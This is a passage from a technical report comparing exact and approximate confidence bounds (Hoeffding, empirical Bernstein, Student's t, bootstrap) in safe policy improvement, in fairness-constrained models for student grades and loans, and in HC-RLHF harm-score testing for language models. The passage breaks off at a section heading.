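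The gamma data illustrate this. With 2,000 observations, non-normality changes the t bound's error rate by only about 0.3 percentage points. But if the true mean fell by 3%, from 100 to 97, after the company had collected its data, the t bound would be above the new mean about 60% of the time, according to a calculation made for this report. Collecting more data before the fall would raise this rate, because the bound would be closer to the old mean of 100. The exact bound would be too high only about 2% of the time, because its margin happens to be wide enough to absorb the change. The margin isn't guaranteed to be wide enough, however, and a fall of 6% would use up nearly all of it.

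The argument is therefore good for large samples of moderately skewed data but much weaker when harms are rare. In the earlier case with a limit of one harm in a thousand, Student's t passed a violating model in 22% of samples with no change in the environment. A later change would add to that error.

### Bootstrapping with a learned model

The importance weights themselves are another source of the large data requirements. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a result that the data needed by methods based on importance weights grow exponentially with the number of steps. When they used High Confidence Policy Improvement as a benchmark on small random problems, it performed best with δ = 0.9, a setting that allows an error 90% of the time. (In their title, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the old policy where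 data are scarce, not resampling.)

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, kept the bootstrap but replaced the weighted average with less variable estimates. Their first method learns a model of the environment from the old trajectories, simulates the new policy in that model and averages its returns. It repeats this for 2,000 resampled sets of trajectories and takes the 5th percentile as the lower bound. Their second method, weighted doubly robust, uses self-normalized importance weights and subtracts a correction calculated from the model. The correction cancels much of the noise in the weights, and the estimate still approaches the true value with more data, even if the model is wrong.

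They tested both on a 100-step version of mountain car, with a random old policy, and on CliffWorld, where an agent has to get past cliffs to reach a goal. They repeated the mountain car experiment 400 times at each sample size and the CliffWorld experiment 100 times. Both methods generally gave tighter lower bounds from less data than BCa with importance weights. Error rates were about 5% or lower, except with only two trajectories, where every method could exceed 5%. But with 100 repetitions, an observed rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the CliffWorld experiment couldn't reliably distinguish 5% from 8%.

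In CliffWorld, Hanna and colleagues also gave the methods a type of model that couldn't represent the true dynamics. The model-based bound then quickly settled at a value that was too low. This error happened to be safe, but a model that was wrong in the other direction would have made the bound too high, and more data wouldn't have corrected it. The poor model also loosened the doubly robust bound, which was looser than the bound from importance weights alone until the sample was fairly large.

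The researchers derived a limit on the model's bias. For trajectories of L steps with a maximum reward of r_max per step, the bias is at most

2√2 · L · r_max · √D,

where D measures how much the model's distribution of trajectories differs from the real one under the new policy. In principle, subtracting this from the lower bound would protect against bias. But L · r_max is the largest possible return, so the correction is too large to be useful, for much the same reason that Hoeffding's inequality failed on mountain car.

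In preliminary experiments, the researchers also found that the bootstrap was overconfident when returns were negative, as when each step subtracts one point. Most weighted returns are close to zero, as in the advertising example, and zero is the best possible score when returns are negative, so the policy looks better than it is. The researchers therefore rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, where weighted returns near zero make the policy look worse than it is.

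Their advice on choosing a method comes down to how strict the guarantee has to be and how good the model is.

| Situation | Method Hanna and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Safety needs a strict guarantee and there is enough data | Exact bound with importance weights |
| The model predicts held-out data well | Model-based bootstrap |
| The model's quality is unknown | Weighted doubly robust bootstrap |
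| The model is known to be poor | Bootstrap with importance weights and rescaled returns |
| The new policy never varies its actions, or nobody knows the old policy's probabilities | Model-based bootstrap |

They caution that self-normalized weights pull the estimate toward the old policy's performance when data are scarce, so the lower bound may be too high if the new policy is worse than the old one. They consider this harmless when testing whether the new policy beats the old one, because the bound should still be below the old policy's performance. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a company that tests against a fixed limit below the old policy's performance.

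Kostrikov and Nachum (2020), in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that the error rate of a model-based bootstrap approaches the intended rate as the amount of data grows, if rewards are bounded and every combination of situation and action that the new policy might reach has at least some minimum probability in the old data. They acknowledge that the second condition almost never holds when situations or actions vary continuously. Without it, a tiny change in the data can change the estimate abruptly, because the model switches from a default value to one based on a single observation.

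They say the intervals are generally too narrow in finite samples, even with good coverage of situations and actions. For example, with one observation, all resamples are identical and the interval is a single point. To correct this, they add two copies of each record, one with its reward raised by a fixed amount and one with it lowered, which makes the resamples more variable. An amount of at least √(3/2) · r_max/(1 − γ) is always enough, where γ is the discount on later rewards. But r_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward, so the amount guaranteed to be enough again depends on the range. A smaller amount can work well in practice, but it comes without a guarantee and the user has to choose it.

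### Asymptotic tests for threshold policies

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, compared exact and asymptotic tests on a simpler kind of decision, which involves only one step. A threshold policy treats everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and the algorithm looks for a cutoff that beats the current one. They ran four methods:

- High Confidence Policy Improvement with Hoeffding's inequality;
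- the same algorithm with Student's t;
- their own CSPI, which tests one cutoff;
- CSPI-MT, which tests several.

All four use 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the test. Unlike the original 2015 algorithm, they directly bound the difference between the new and old policies' performance, so they also account for uncertainty about the old policy's performance.

CSPI uses a doubly robust estimate of this difference, which reduces noise by using a regression to predict each person's outcome. Its lower bound is the estimate minus a normal quantile times the standard error. It chooses the cutoff with the highest product of estimated gain and estimated probability of passing.

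CSPI-MT tests several cutoffs, because a single one chosen from a small part of the data could be the wrong choice. It widens all their confidence bounds using a shared quantile, computed from simulated normal variables with the same correlations as the estimates. When two cutoffs treat nearly the same people, their estimates are highly correlated, so at a 5% error level the quantile stays close to the single-test value of 1.645, compared with about 1.95 for two uncorrelated tests.

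The evaluation used two synthetic data sets in which better cutoffs existed and a third based on a French experiment with 33,797 unemployed people. The experiment compared publicly and privately run job counseling, and the algorithm used age to decide whom to send to the public program. The test with Hoeffding's inequality never found an improvement, although at least half of the possible cutoffs were better than the current one. At a 5% error level, CSPI and CSPI-MT passed more than twice as often as the t-test version on the synthetic data and about 50% more often on the French data.

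The Hoeffding and t versions use the same weighted estimates, so the difference between them comes only from the bound. CSPI's further gain comes from its regression and its rule for choosing a cutoff, since both it and the t version rely on a normal approximation. The comparison with Hoeffding's inequality is also harsh on exact bounds. With 20,000 test observations and the scale the researchers used for the French data, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.097, so to pass, a new cutoff would have had to appear to raise the whole population's re-employment rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The researchers didn't try the empirical Bernstein inequality or the capped bound from 2015.

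To measure false passes, Cho and colleagues made a fourth problem, in which treatment was slightly harmful for everyone and the current policy treated no one. Every change of policy was therefore an error, so this experiment avoids the 2015 study's uncertainty about how many candidates were unsafe. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain and skipping the test led to an error more than 80% of the time. All the tests stayed below the intended rate, at 20 error levels from 1% to 20% with 500 simulations each. (The article gives the sample size as 12,000 in one place and 2,000 in another.)

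This is better evidence for asymptotic tests than the mountain-car result, but it comes from favorable data. The outcomes were normally distributed and treatment was assigned by a fair coin, so no weight exceeded 2. A normal approximation should work well under those conditions, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with rare harms or very large weights.

### Learning and testing on the same data

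All of these algorithms hold out part of their data from the search so they can use it for the test. *SNPL*, the 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, uses all the data for both and compensates by adding random noise to the search. It computes a lower bound for each policy in turn, adds noise to the bound and to the threshold of zero, and keeps the policy if the noisy bound is above the noisy threshold. It stops after a set number of policies. It then recomputes the bounds without noise and returns the best of the kept policies that pass, or the current policy if none do.

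The noise ensures that changing one observation can multiply the probability of any selection by at most e^ε, where ε is a small number. This limits how far the search can exploit chance patterns in the data. To cover what dependence remains, the final bounds use a stricter error level,

α′ = (α − d) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/d)/2) ),

where α is the level the user wants and d is any number between 0 and α. With the settings in their experiments (α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1/√n), the best choice of d gives α′ of about 0.081, so the correction costs little.

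The method has a finite-sample version, which uses an empirical Bernstein inequality with importance weights, and an asymptotic version, which uses normal quantiles with doubly robust estimates. The researchers tested both on data from a technology company that wanted to send text messages only to users who would respond to them. The data had about 13,000 observations, and the researchers considered 2,949 possible policies. A policy had to maintain user retention and raise messaging costs by no more than 50%. They compared the method with splitting the data in three different proportions and with testing all the policies under a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of tests.

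With the finite-sample bounds and about 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of 300 simulations, compared with 34% for the best alternative. All the methods used the same bounds, so the gain came from how SNPL used the data. With the asymptotic bounds and 1,000 observations, SNPL's detection rate was about 0.3 higher than the best alternative's, a 50% relative increase, which implies a rate of roughly 0.9.

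Avoiding a split didn't necessarily make the margins narrower. By this report's own calculation from the article's formula, with ten policies kept, the variance term in SNPL's finite-sample margin is 28% smaller than with the Bonferroni correction but 14% larger than with a split that keeps 75% of the data for the test. SNPL could still do better than that split because it doesn't depend on one policy chosen using a small, noisy part of the data.

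The finite-sample version needed far more data than the asymptotic one. Judging from the reported gains, it had a detection rate of about 0.8 with 8,000 observations, while the asymptotic version reached about 0.9 with 1,000. The asymptotic version also has a less variable estimate, so this eightfold difference overstates the effect of the bound alone.

SNPL and the Bonferroni method made no errors with either kind of bound, and neither did data splitting with finite-sample bounds. Data splitting with asymptotic bounds had an error rate below 10% when there were more than 500 observations. With 500 or fewer, the rate reached 44% when 75% of the data went into learning, which left at most 125 observations for the test. This rate is the share of bad policies among those returned, which the guarantee doesn't limit. For example, if the algorithm had returned a new policy in a fifth of the simulations,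 a 44% share would mean a false pass in about 9% of all simulations, within the allowed 10%.

SNPL's advantage also depends on the problem. Cho and colleagues report that the Bonferroni method produced larger gains than SNPL once the asymptotic tests had 4,000 observations. On synthetic data with 2,500 policies, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of simulations, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for learning.

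## Fairness constraints on grades, loans and learned representations

A fairness constraint limits how differently a model treats two groups, so the quantity to bound is usually a difference between two averages. In the policy experiments, importance weights made the possible range of the data enormous. But when a model predicts grades, the range comes from a known scale, so Hoeffding's inequality should give a tighter bound. Student's t should also do well, because any skewness the two groups share cancels in the difference.

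### Predicting the grades of 43,303 students

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 university students in Brazil to predict each student's grade-point average (GPA) in the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. A GPA runs from 0 (all F's) to 4 (all A's). The researchers measured discrimination as the average prediction error (predicted GPA minus actual GPA) for women minus the average error for men. The constraint allowed a gap of at most 0.05 in either direction, with δ = 0.05.

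Ordinary linear regression had a gap of −0.28, so it underrated women relative to men. A neural network and a random forest both had gaps of −0.27. The researchers then ran three versions of QNDLR, their algorithm that tests with Student's t. Two of these also penalized the gap during training, which affects the choice of candidate but not the test. The three versions had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, but slightly larger squared errors. Training with a penalty but no test left a gap of −0.26 or −0.04, depending on the penalty's weight.

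The researchers evaluated the algorithms by training each one 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. QNDLR returned a model every time. But any two of these training sets differ by only one student, so the 43,303 successes provide little more evidence than one would. They give almost no information about how often the algorithm would return a violating model on fresh data, which is the probability that δ limits.

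### Both margins on the student data

Thomas and colleagues reported results on these students for QNDLR but not for NDLR, which tests with Hoeffding's inequality. The formulas suggest that NDLR would have returned NSF every time.

Both algorithms pair each woman in the safety data with a man, subtract his prediction error from hers, and discard anyone left over from the larger group. Each pair provides one observation. The margins below are original calculations and depend on four assumptions:

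- The safety data are 80% of the records, or 34,642 students, as in the published algorithm.
- Half of these students are women, which gives 17,321 pairs. The article doesn't give the actual numbers.
- The model's predictions stay between 0 and 4. An error then lies between −4 and 4, and the difference between two errors lies between −8 and 8, so the range is 16.
- Prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, so their differences have a standard deviation of 1.13.

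With half of δ assigned to each direction, Hoeffding's margin is 16 × √(ln 40 / 34,642), or 0.165, and Student's t margin is 1.96 × 1.13 / √17,321, or 0.017. Hoeffding's margin is more than three times the permitted gap, so a model would fail even with no gap in the sample. With Student's t, a sample gap of 0.03 gives an upper bound of 0.047, so the model passes. The university would need records of about 472,000 students to shrink Hoeffding's margin to 0.05.

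If one group is smaller, there are fewer pairs and all the margins widen.

| Share of students in the smaller group | Pairs | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17,321 | 0.165 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| 40% | 13,857 | 0.185 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 30% | 10,393 | 0.213 | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 3,464 | 0.369 | 0.104 | 0.038 |

The empirical Bernstein inequality would have allowed an exact test on these data. With groups of equal size, it would pass a model with a sample gap of up to 0.015. The candidate search would have to aim for a smaller gap than QNDLR's 0.03. Such models exist, since the third version of QNDLR has a gap of 0.01.

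Pairing also makes Hoeffding's margin wider than necessary. The inequality's general form allows independent observations with different ranges, so each student can be counted separately, with a range of 8. For equal groups, this reduces the margin by a factor of √2, to 0.117, still more than twice the limit. Separating the pairs doesn't narrow the Student's t margin if the groups are equal, because the variance of the estimated gap stays the same.

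NDLR's user has to supply the range, which the supplement to the 2019 article describes in one place as the range of the variable being averaged and in another as the largest possible size of a prediction error. Under the second description, a user would enter 4 instead of 16 and get a margin of 0.041. A model with a small enough gap could then pass, but the bound would no longer be exact, because the proof requires the range of the paired differences.

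### Simulated applicants

The supplement compares both algorithms on the hiring simulation described earlier. The permitted gap was 0.1 and δ was 0.05, with 200 trials at each sample size. NDLR needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of trials, while QNDLR needed about 10,000. NDLR never returned a model that violated the constraint, and QNDLR returned one in fewer than 5% of trials.

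The simulated scores are supposed to lie between −3 and 3, so the paired differences have a range of 24. With that range, Hoeffding's margin falls to 0.1 at about 266,000 applicants, close to the observed 300,000. Student's t reaches the same margin with about 1,900 applicants, far fewer than QNDLR needed. The rest of QNDLR's requirement probably comes from the candidate search, which uses only a fifth of the data. With few applicants, a model whose gap looks small in the candidate data often has a larger gap in the safety data.

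NDLR's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this simulation. The researchers drew aptitudes from normal distributions centered at 1 and −1, so about 2% of applicants should score outside the stated limits, and no finite range covers every possible score. This probably made no practical difference, since NDLR made no errors, but it shows how easily a user can enter a range that the data exceed.

The fairness constraint raises the error here, whichever bound the test uses. The most accurate line has a mean squared error of 0.67. Among lines with a gap of at most 0.1, the lowest error is about 0.91, by an original calculation. More data can narrow the confidence margin but can't remove this increase in error.

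### Classifying students under five definitions of fairness

Thomas and colleagues also used the student records to predict whether a student's GPA would be at least 3.0. They tested five definitions of fairness between women and men.

| Definition | What the test compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of each group predicted to reach 3.0 | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
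| Demographic parity | The same shares | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False-negative rates, among students who do reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | False-positive rates, among students who don't | Difference of at most 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates | Combined tolerance of 0.35 |

They ran 250 trials at each training size. In each trial, they trained a model on a sample of the records and evaluated it on a larger set of other students. The Hoeffding and t versions each violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials, for every fairness definition and training size. Ordinary classifiers typically violated it at every size. They also tried Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods that include fairness in training but don't run a safety test. Both often returned unfair models when they had little data, even under the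 definitions they were designed for.

These results are stronger evidence for the tests than the mountain-car results, because violating models were clearly common on these data. They still don't separate the safety test's contribution from that of the candidate search, which already avoids models predicted to fail. With 250 trials, the standard error is also about 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a true violation rate of 5% from one of 6%.

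The researchers plotted the data requirements as curves and called the amounts reasonable. Both versions returned models consistently once they had enough data. The Hoeffding version did better than in regression because the range of a yes-or-no prediction is only 1. Suppose a model predicts success for half of the students sampled from each group, and a test of demographic parity bounds each group's share of predicted successes from above and below, using a quarter of δ for each bound. The test then needs about 390 students per group in the safety data with Hoeffding's inequality and 224 with Student's t. Hoeffding's inequality therefore needs 1.7 times as much data, compared with almost 100 times for the grade predictions.

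Hoeffding's inequality is only slightly loose here because it assumes the largest possible variance, and a share of one half has that variance. It is looser for errors in predicted grades, which mostly lie within about one point of zero, while the formula allows for differences of 8 points in either direction.

### The case for quasi-Seldonian algorithms

Thomas and colleagues place QNDLR between two extremes. One is NDLR, which can need too much data to be practical. The other is a rule that would release a model unless someone could use the available data to show with high confidence that it violates the constraint. This rule can return a model with any amount of data, but it only protects the designer from a charge of negligence, and the researchers say it gives no satisfying guarantee. QNDLR can work with practical amounts of data and still gives the user a rough estimate of how likely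 a violation is.

The need for more data is a strong argument against Hoeffding's inequality but a weaker one against exact bounds in general. In the simulated hiring problem, the empirical Bernstein margin falls to 0.1 at about 14,000 applicants, compared with 266,000 for Hoeffding's and 1,900 for Student's t. So most of the difference between NDLR and QNDLR comes from using Hoeffding's inequality rather than from requiring an exact bound. The researchers suggest the empirical Bernstein inequality as an improvement to their classification algorithm. A test using it would still need about seven times as much data as the t-test, which would matter to a university with 5,000 records.

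Their second argument is that scientists routinely use Student's t and the bootstrap, including in high-risk medical research. This precedent fits fairness constraints fairly well, because many medical trials compare the averages of two groups, as a fairness test does. If a model predicts success for 50% of one group and 65% of the other, the skewness of the paired differences has a magnitude of about 0.2. With 224 pairs, that changes the error rate of a 5% t bound by less than 0.2 percentage points. For the student grades, with 17,321 pairs, even a skewness of 2 would change the error rate by no more than that.

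The precedent is much weaker for a limit on a chatbot's harm rate, because there is no second group to cancel the skewness. It can also fail for fairness constraints when a group is so small and the error so rare that the safety data may contain no errors from that group. Medical trials also usually test a treatment that researchers chose in advance, whereas a candidate search looks for a model that will pass the test.

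### The warnings about labels

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know which false assumptions a quasi-Seldonian algorithm makes, and that a researcher could propose one whose assumptions make it irresponsible to use. They therefore ask researchers to state the assumptions clearly and to aim for an error rate of at most about δ on most problems. The pseudocode for QNDLR follows this advice by first stating the assumption that the estimated gap is normally distributed.

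Stating this assumption, though, doesn't show the user whether the sample is large enough. Reporting the number of people in the smaller group, and how many of them experienced the outcome in question, would help more.

Thomas and colleagues don't always follow their own warning against calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian. Their article describes QNDLR as a variant of "our Seldonian algorithm", although it is only quasi-Seldonian. In the results, the only sign of the difference is the word "approximately", in the claim that the gap will be within 0.05 with "approximately" 95% probability. A reader who misses that word could easily take the result for an exact guarantee. The same qualification appears in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the article by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues.

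Designers can now relax the assumption that the environment won't change, which weakens the group's 2015 defense that assuming normality may be minor by comparison. In *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, Giguere (2021) built versions of the Hoeffding and Student's t tests that allow for a change in the population after release. When he changed the racial makeup of the student population in experiments on discrimination by sex, ordinary Seldonian algorithms violated the constraints too often, while those using the new tests kept to them. The new algorithms generally needed more data and returned less accurate models, though for demographic parity the t version needed about as much data as ordinary Seldonian algorithms.

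### RobinHood and constraints with several parts

Some fairness constraints aren't simple averages. Disparate impact, for example, depends on the ratio of two rates, and a ratio of sample rates is a biased estimate of the true ratio. RobinHood, a 2019 algorithm, handles such constraints by bounding each rate separately and combining the bounds.

Suppose a bank approves loans for 40% of women and 45% of men in its safety data, each with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The women's rate could be as low as 35% and the men's as high as 50%, so the lower bound on the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. This is below 0.80, so the policy fails the test for the 80% rule even though the sample ratio is 0.89. If the confidence interval for the denominator includes zero, the ratio has no finite upper bound, and the algorithm can't certify a constraint that requires one.

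RobinHood was designed for data that show only the result of the decision made. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The algorithm therefore uses importance weights to estimate how a new policy would have performed, and these weights can enlarge the range again.

Its designers tried it on loan approval, criminal recidivism and a tutoring system. They used Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t in most experiments. In the tutoring experiment, they used bootstrap intervals for what they called the bootstrap's variance-reduction properties. Resampling doesn't make the estimate less variable, so the practical benefit was presumably a narrower interval.

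The tasks also differed in the share of all the data used for the safety test, which was 24% for loans and recidivism and 48% for tutoring. With the same total amount of data, Hoeffding's margin would be 41% wider for loans and recidivism than for tutoring, and the t margin would be wider by almost the same percentage. A comparison of the three tasks therefore wouldn't isolate the effect of the bound.

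Combining separate bounds lets the user enter almost any formula, but it requires more data because it allows for the worst error in every rate at the same time, and independent errors rarely coincide. For the difference between two rates near 50%, bounding the rates separately takes about 2.6 times as much data as bounding the difference directly with Student's t. With Hoeffding's inequality, the factor is about 2.4. Part of the increase comes from dividing δ among more bounds.

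### Dividing δ among several bounds

If a test divides δ equally among k bounds, Hoeffding's margin is proportional to √(ln(k/δ)). In large samples, the t margin is proportional to the normal quantile for 1 − δ/k. The table shows both margins at δ = 0.05, relative to the margin for a single bound.

| Number of bounds | Hoeffding margin | Student's t margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
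| 4 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 1.88 |

With 50 bounds, Hoeffding's inequality needs 2.3 times as much data as with one, and Student's t needs 3.5 times as much. For a rate near 50%, Hoeffding's margin is 49% wider than the t margin with one bound, but only 20% wider with 50. Hoeffding's formula overstates the probability of a large error, but for rates near 50% this widens the margin less at stricter error levels.

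Dividing the allowed error among several bounds also makes the t-test's approximation worse in relative terms, because the normal approximation is less accurate far out in the tail. For a sample of 1,600 from data with a skewness of 2, the first-order skewness formula implies that an upper t bound set to err 5% of the time errs about 5.6% of the time, which is 11% too often. A bound set to err 0.1% of the time errs about 0.16% of the time, which is 56% too often. With 50 bounds set at 0.1%, the total chance of error could reach 7.8%, whereas with exact bounds it can't exceed 5%.

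NDLR and QNDLR give half of δ to each direction of the gap, but this split is unnecessary because a model can't violate both limits at once. If women's average error is too high relative to men's, a false pass can occur only if the upper bound on the gap is too low. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound in the other direction. Each bound could therefore use all of δ without raising the chance of a false pass above δ. This would reduce the data needed for a given margin by 19% with Hoeffding's inequality and by 30% with Student's t.

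### Learned representations

The constraints so far apply to one model with a known purpose. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) sought a guarantee for every model that others might build from the same data. A representation is a list of numbers that a learned model calculates from a person's record and that other models use as input. A company might supply representations without knowing whether its customers will predict income, illness or something else. The researchers designed their algorithm, FRG, to achieve demographic parity within a chosen limit in all such predictions.

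FRG trains and tests a candidate in the usual way but adds an adversary, a model that predicts a person's sex or other sensitive attribute from the representation. In principle, no later model could produce a larger gap than the best possible adversary. The safety test therefore bounds the gap in the adversary's predictions, using Student's t with half of δ for each direction.

Luo and colleagues first tried Hoeffding's inequality but found it "overly conservative" for their data. Their smallest data set, Adult, has about 41,000 census records, of which FRG used roughly 2,460 for the safety test. One sex makes up a third of the records, so there are about 817 pairs. With δ = 0.1, as in the main experiments, Hoeffding's margin for the paired differences is 0.086. They tried limits of 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, and with this margin no representation could have met the first two. If the adversary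 guesses "woman" for a tenth of each group, the t margin is about 0.024. Counting people separately instead of in pairs would have reduced Hoeffding's margin to 0.052, making it possible to meet the 0.08 limit.

The problem was greater for Income, which has 195,000 records and five categories of marital status. The test bounds 25 rates from both sides, so each of the 50 bounds gets a fiftieth of δ. Two of the categories each contain only 2% of people, or about 234 people in the safety data. Hoeffding's margin for a rate in a group of that size is 0.115. Comparing the two smallest groups adds their margins, giving 0.23, which is above the strictest limit of 0.16.

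The researchers trained FRG 20 times for each setting on each of three data sets. It stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods violated the limit too often on at least some data. One of them, FARE, also gives a high-confidence bound and rarely violated the limits, but its bounds were often several times the limit the researchers wanted.

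Twenty runs can't establish that violations occur at most 10% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, there would still be a 21% chance of two or fewer violations. Even with no violations, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound would be 13.9%. The results show that FRG did better than most of its competitors, but they don't test the t bound's coverage closely.

The adversary may be a weaker point than the choice of bound. Suppose women make up a third of the population and the representation is a single number, which is 1 for 60% of women and 40% of men. Even among people with a 1, only 43% are women, so an adversary that always predicts the likelier sex would predict "man" for everyone. Its predictions would not differ between the sexes and would have no variance, so the t bound on the gap would be zero. But a later model that approves everyone with a 1 would have a gap of 20 percentage points.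 With enough data, an exact bound would be just as misleading, because it would also bound the gap in the adversary's predictions and not the gap a later model could produce. Luo and colleagues list access to an optimal adversary among their assumptions, along with independent data and a sample large enough for the central limit theorem.

They also tried a version that needs no adversary. It bounds the gap using mutual information, a measure of how much the representation reveals about the sensitive attribute. That bound was so loose that the representations had little practical use.

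A wide margin in the candidate search can have a similar effect. In a test with a limit of 0.035 and δ = 0.01, FRG returned nothing when the researchers multiplied the predicted bound by 1.5 or less. With a factor of 2, it always returned a representation, and predictions from it scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a factor of 2.25 or more, it still always returned one, but the score fell to 0.50. Those representations passed the test because they contained no useful information, so a high rate of returned solutions doesn't by itself show that a bound is practical.

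Luo and colleagues justified Student's t by its wide use in high-risk fields and by the low failure rates in the 2019 fairness experiments and in their own experiments. They wrote that FRG's interval method can be replaced, and named the empirical Bernstein inequality, bounds on the whole distribution such as Anderson's, and the bootstrap as alternatives. They didn't compare these methods, and wrote that a rigorous comparison deserves its own study.

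## Language-model fine-tuning with a t-test on harm scores

In the fairness tests, the range came from a known scale, such as a GPA that can't exceed 4. When a company fine-tunes a language model, the harm score often comes from another neural network, whose output has no stated maximum. The company can't apply Hoeffding's inequality to such a score until it bounds the score's range. Chittepu and colleagues faced this problem in their 2025 method, High-Confidence Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (HC-RLHF), and used Student's t instead.

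### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to make a language model's answers match what people want. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model.

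Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous, so Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, trains two networks instead of using a single score for both. A reward model scores helpfulness, and a cost model, trained on people's judgments of which answer is more harmful, scores harm. Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit τ, but Safe RLHF doesn't give the probability that the finished model meets that limit.

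HC-RLHF adds a safety test for this purpose. Its constraint function is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where C is the cost model's score, x is a random prompt and y is the language model's answer.

### The training constraint and the safety test

During training, HC-RLHF uses a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint: the average cost plus K standard deviations must be at most τ. With B answers in a training batch and m prompts in the safety data,

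K = 4 · t(1−δ, B−1) / √B + 2 · t(1−δ, m−1) / √m.

The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in experiments.

For the safety test, the trained model answers the safety prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The model passes if the upper t bound on its average cost is at most τ. (The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero and never subtracts τ, evidently an oversight, so it is correct only when τ is zero.)

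The training constraint is far stricter than the test. With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 safety prompts, as in the main experiments, the test's margin is 0.02 standard deviations. K is about 0.5 if B counts the 128 answers across all four GPUs, and about 0.97 if it counts only the 32 on each. A candidate that meets the training constraint on new prompts is therefore below the limit by 24 to 48 times the test's margin and will practically always pass.

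Appendix B of the article gives the version of the test that uses Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires limits on the score, but Chittepu and colleagues don't discuss where those limits would come from.

### Limiting a learned score

A company could calculate the highest score its cost model can produce, at least for some network designs, but this would probably be far above any score observed in practice. The practical options are to clip or squash the score, both of which change the quantity that the test certifies. Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen interval with the nearest endpoint. Squashing applies a function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

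Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a cost of 30 and the rest have a cost of −2. The average cost is 1.2, so the model violates a limit of zero. If the company clips costs at 10, the average falls to −0.8 and the model meets the limit. If it applies the sigmoid instead, the average is 0.21, well below the 0.5 that corresponds to a cost of zero. With enough data, an exact bound would certify the model in both cases, but the guarantee would be correct only for the transformed cost, not the original one.

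Clipping at the lower end is safe because replacing a cost of −50 with −20 can only raise the average, so an upper bound on the new average is also an upper bound on the old one. Only clipping at the upper end weakens the guarantee, because it can lower the average, which was also the problem with capping weighted costs in off-policy evaluation.

The average of the unclipped scores isn't necessarily a better measure of harm, though, because cost models aren't trained to make a score of 30 mean three times as much harm as a score of 10. A company can reasonably define harm as the clipped score, provided it fixes the clipping interval before looking at the safety data and sets its limit on the clipped scale.

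Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train their cost model on labels of harmful or harmless and apply a sigmoid, so the score is bounded from the start, with a range of 1. Under their theorem, the exact optimum of the training objective exceeds the cost limit by at most a chosen amount if the penalty is large enough. The theorem doesn't account for sampling error, so "certifiable" in the title doesn't refer to a confidence bound.

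A simpler option is to count the answers whose harm score is above a threshold and use the exact binomial bound. With 80 such answers among 4,000 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on their true share is 2.3%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) similarly certifies the risk of generated text, but combines a binomial bound with a second finite-sample bound because either can be tighter. It can also certify several configurations of a system at once by dividing δ among them.

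### Both margins on 4,000 prompts

As an invented example, suppose a company clips its harm scores to between −20 and 20, a range of 40. On 4,000 safety prompts, the clipped scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 7. The limit is zero and δ is 0.1.

| Bound | Margin | Upper bound | Verdict | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.142 | −0.358 | Pass | 4,000 |
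| Empirical Bernstein | 0.341 | −0.159 | Pass | 18,300 |
| Hoeffding | 0.679 | 0.179 | NSF | 91,500 |

Hoeffding's margin is 4.8 times as wide as the t margin, so the test needs about 23 times the data to make it as narrow. But a larger sample is cheaper here than in most earlier examples because the cost model scores the answers automatically. The company needs more prompts and computing time, but no additional human labels.

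The company may not need the extra prompts. If HC-RLHF's training constraint held on new prompts, the average cost would be at least half a standard deviation (3.5 in this example) below the limit. The model would then easily pass Hoeffding's test with 4,000 prompts. By the same reasoning, Chittepu and colleagues could probably have used an exact test on clipped scores and returned the same models.

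Student's t is also fairly reliable at this sample size. Even if the scores had a skewness of 2, its error rate would be 10.4% instead of 10%, according to the first-order formula. Very rare, enormous scores could still make it fail.

### Thirty trials without a failure

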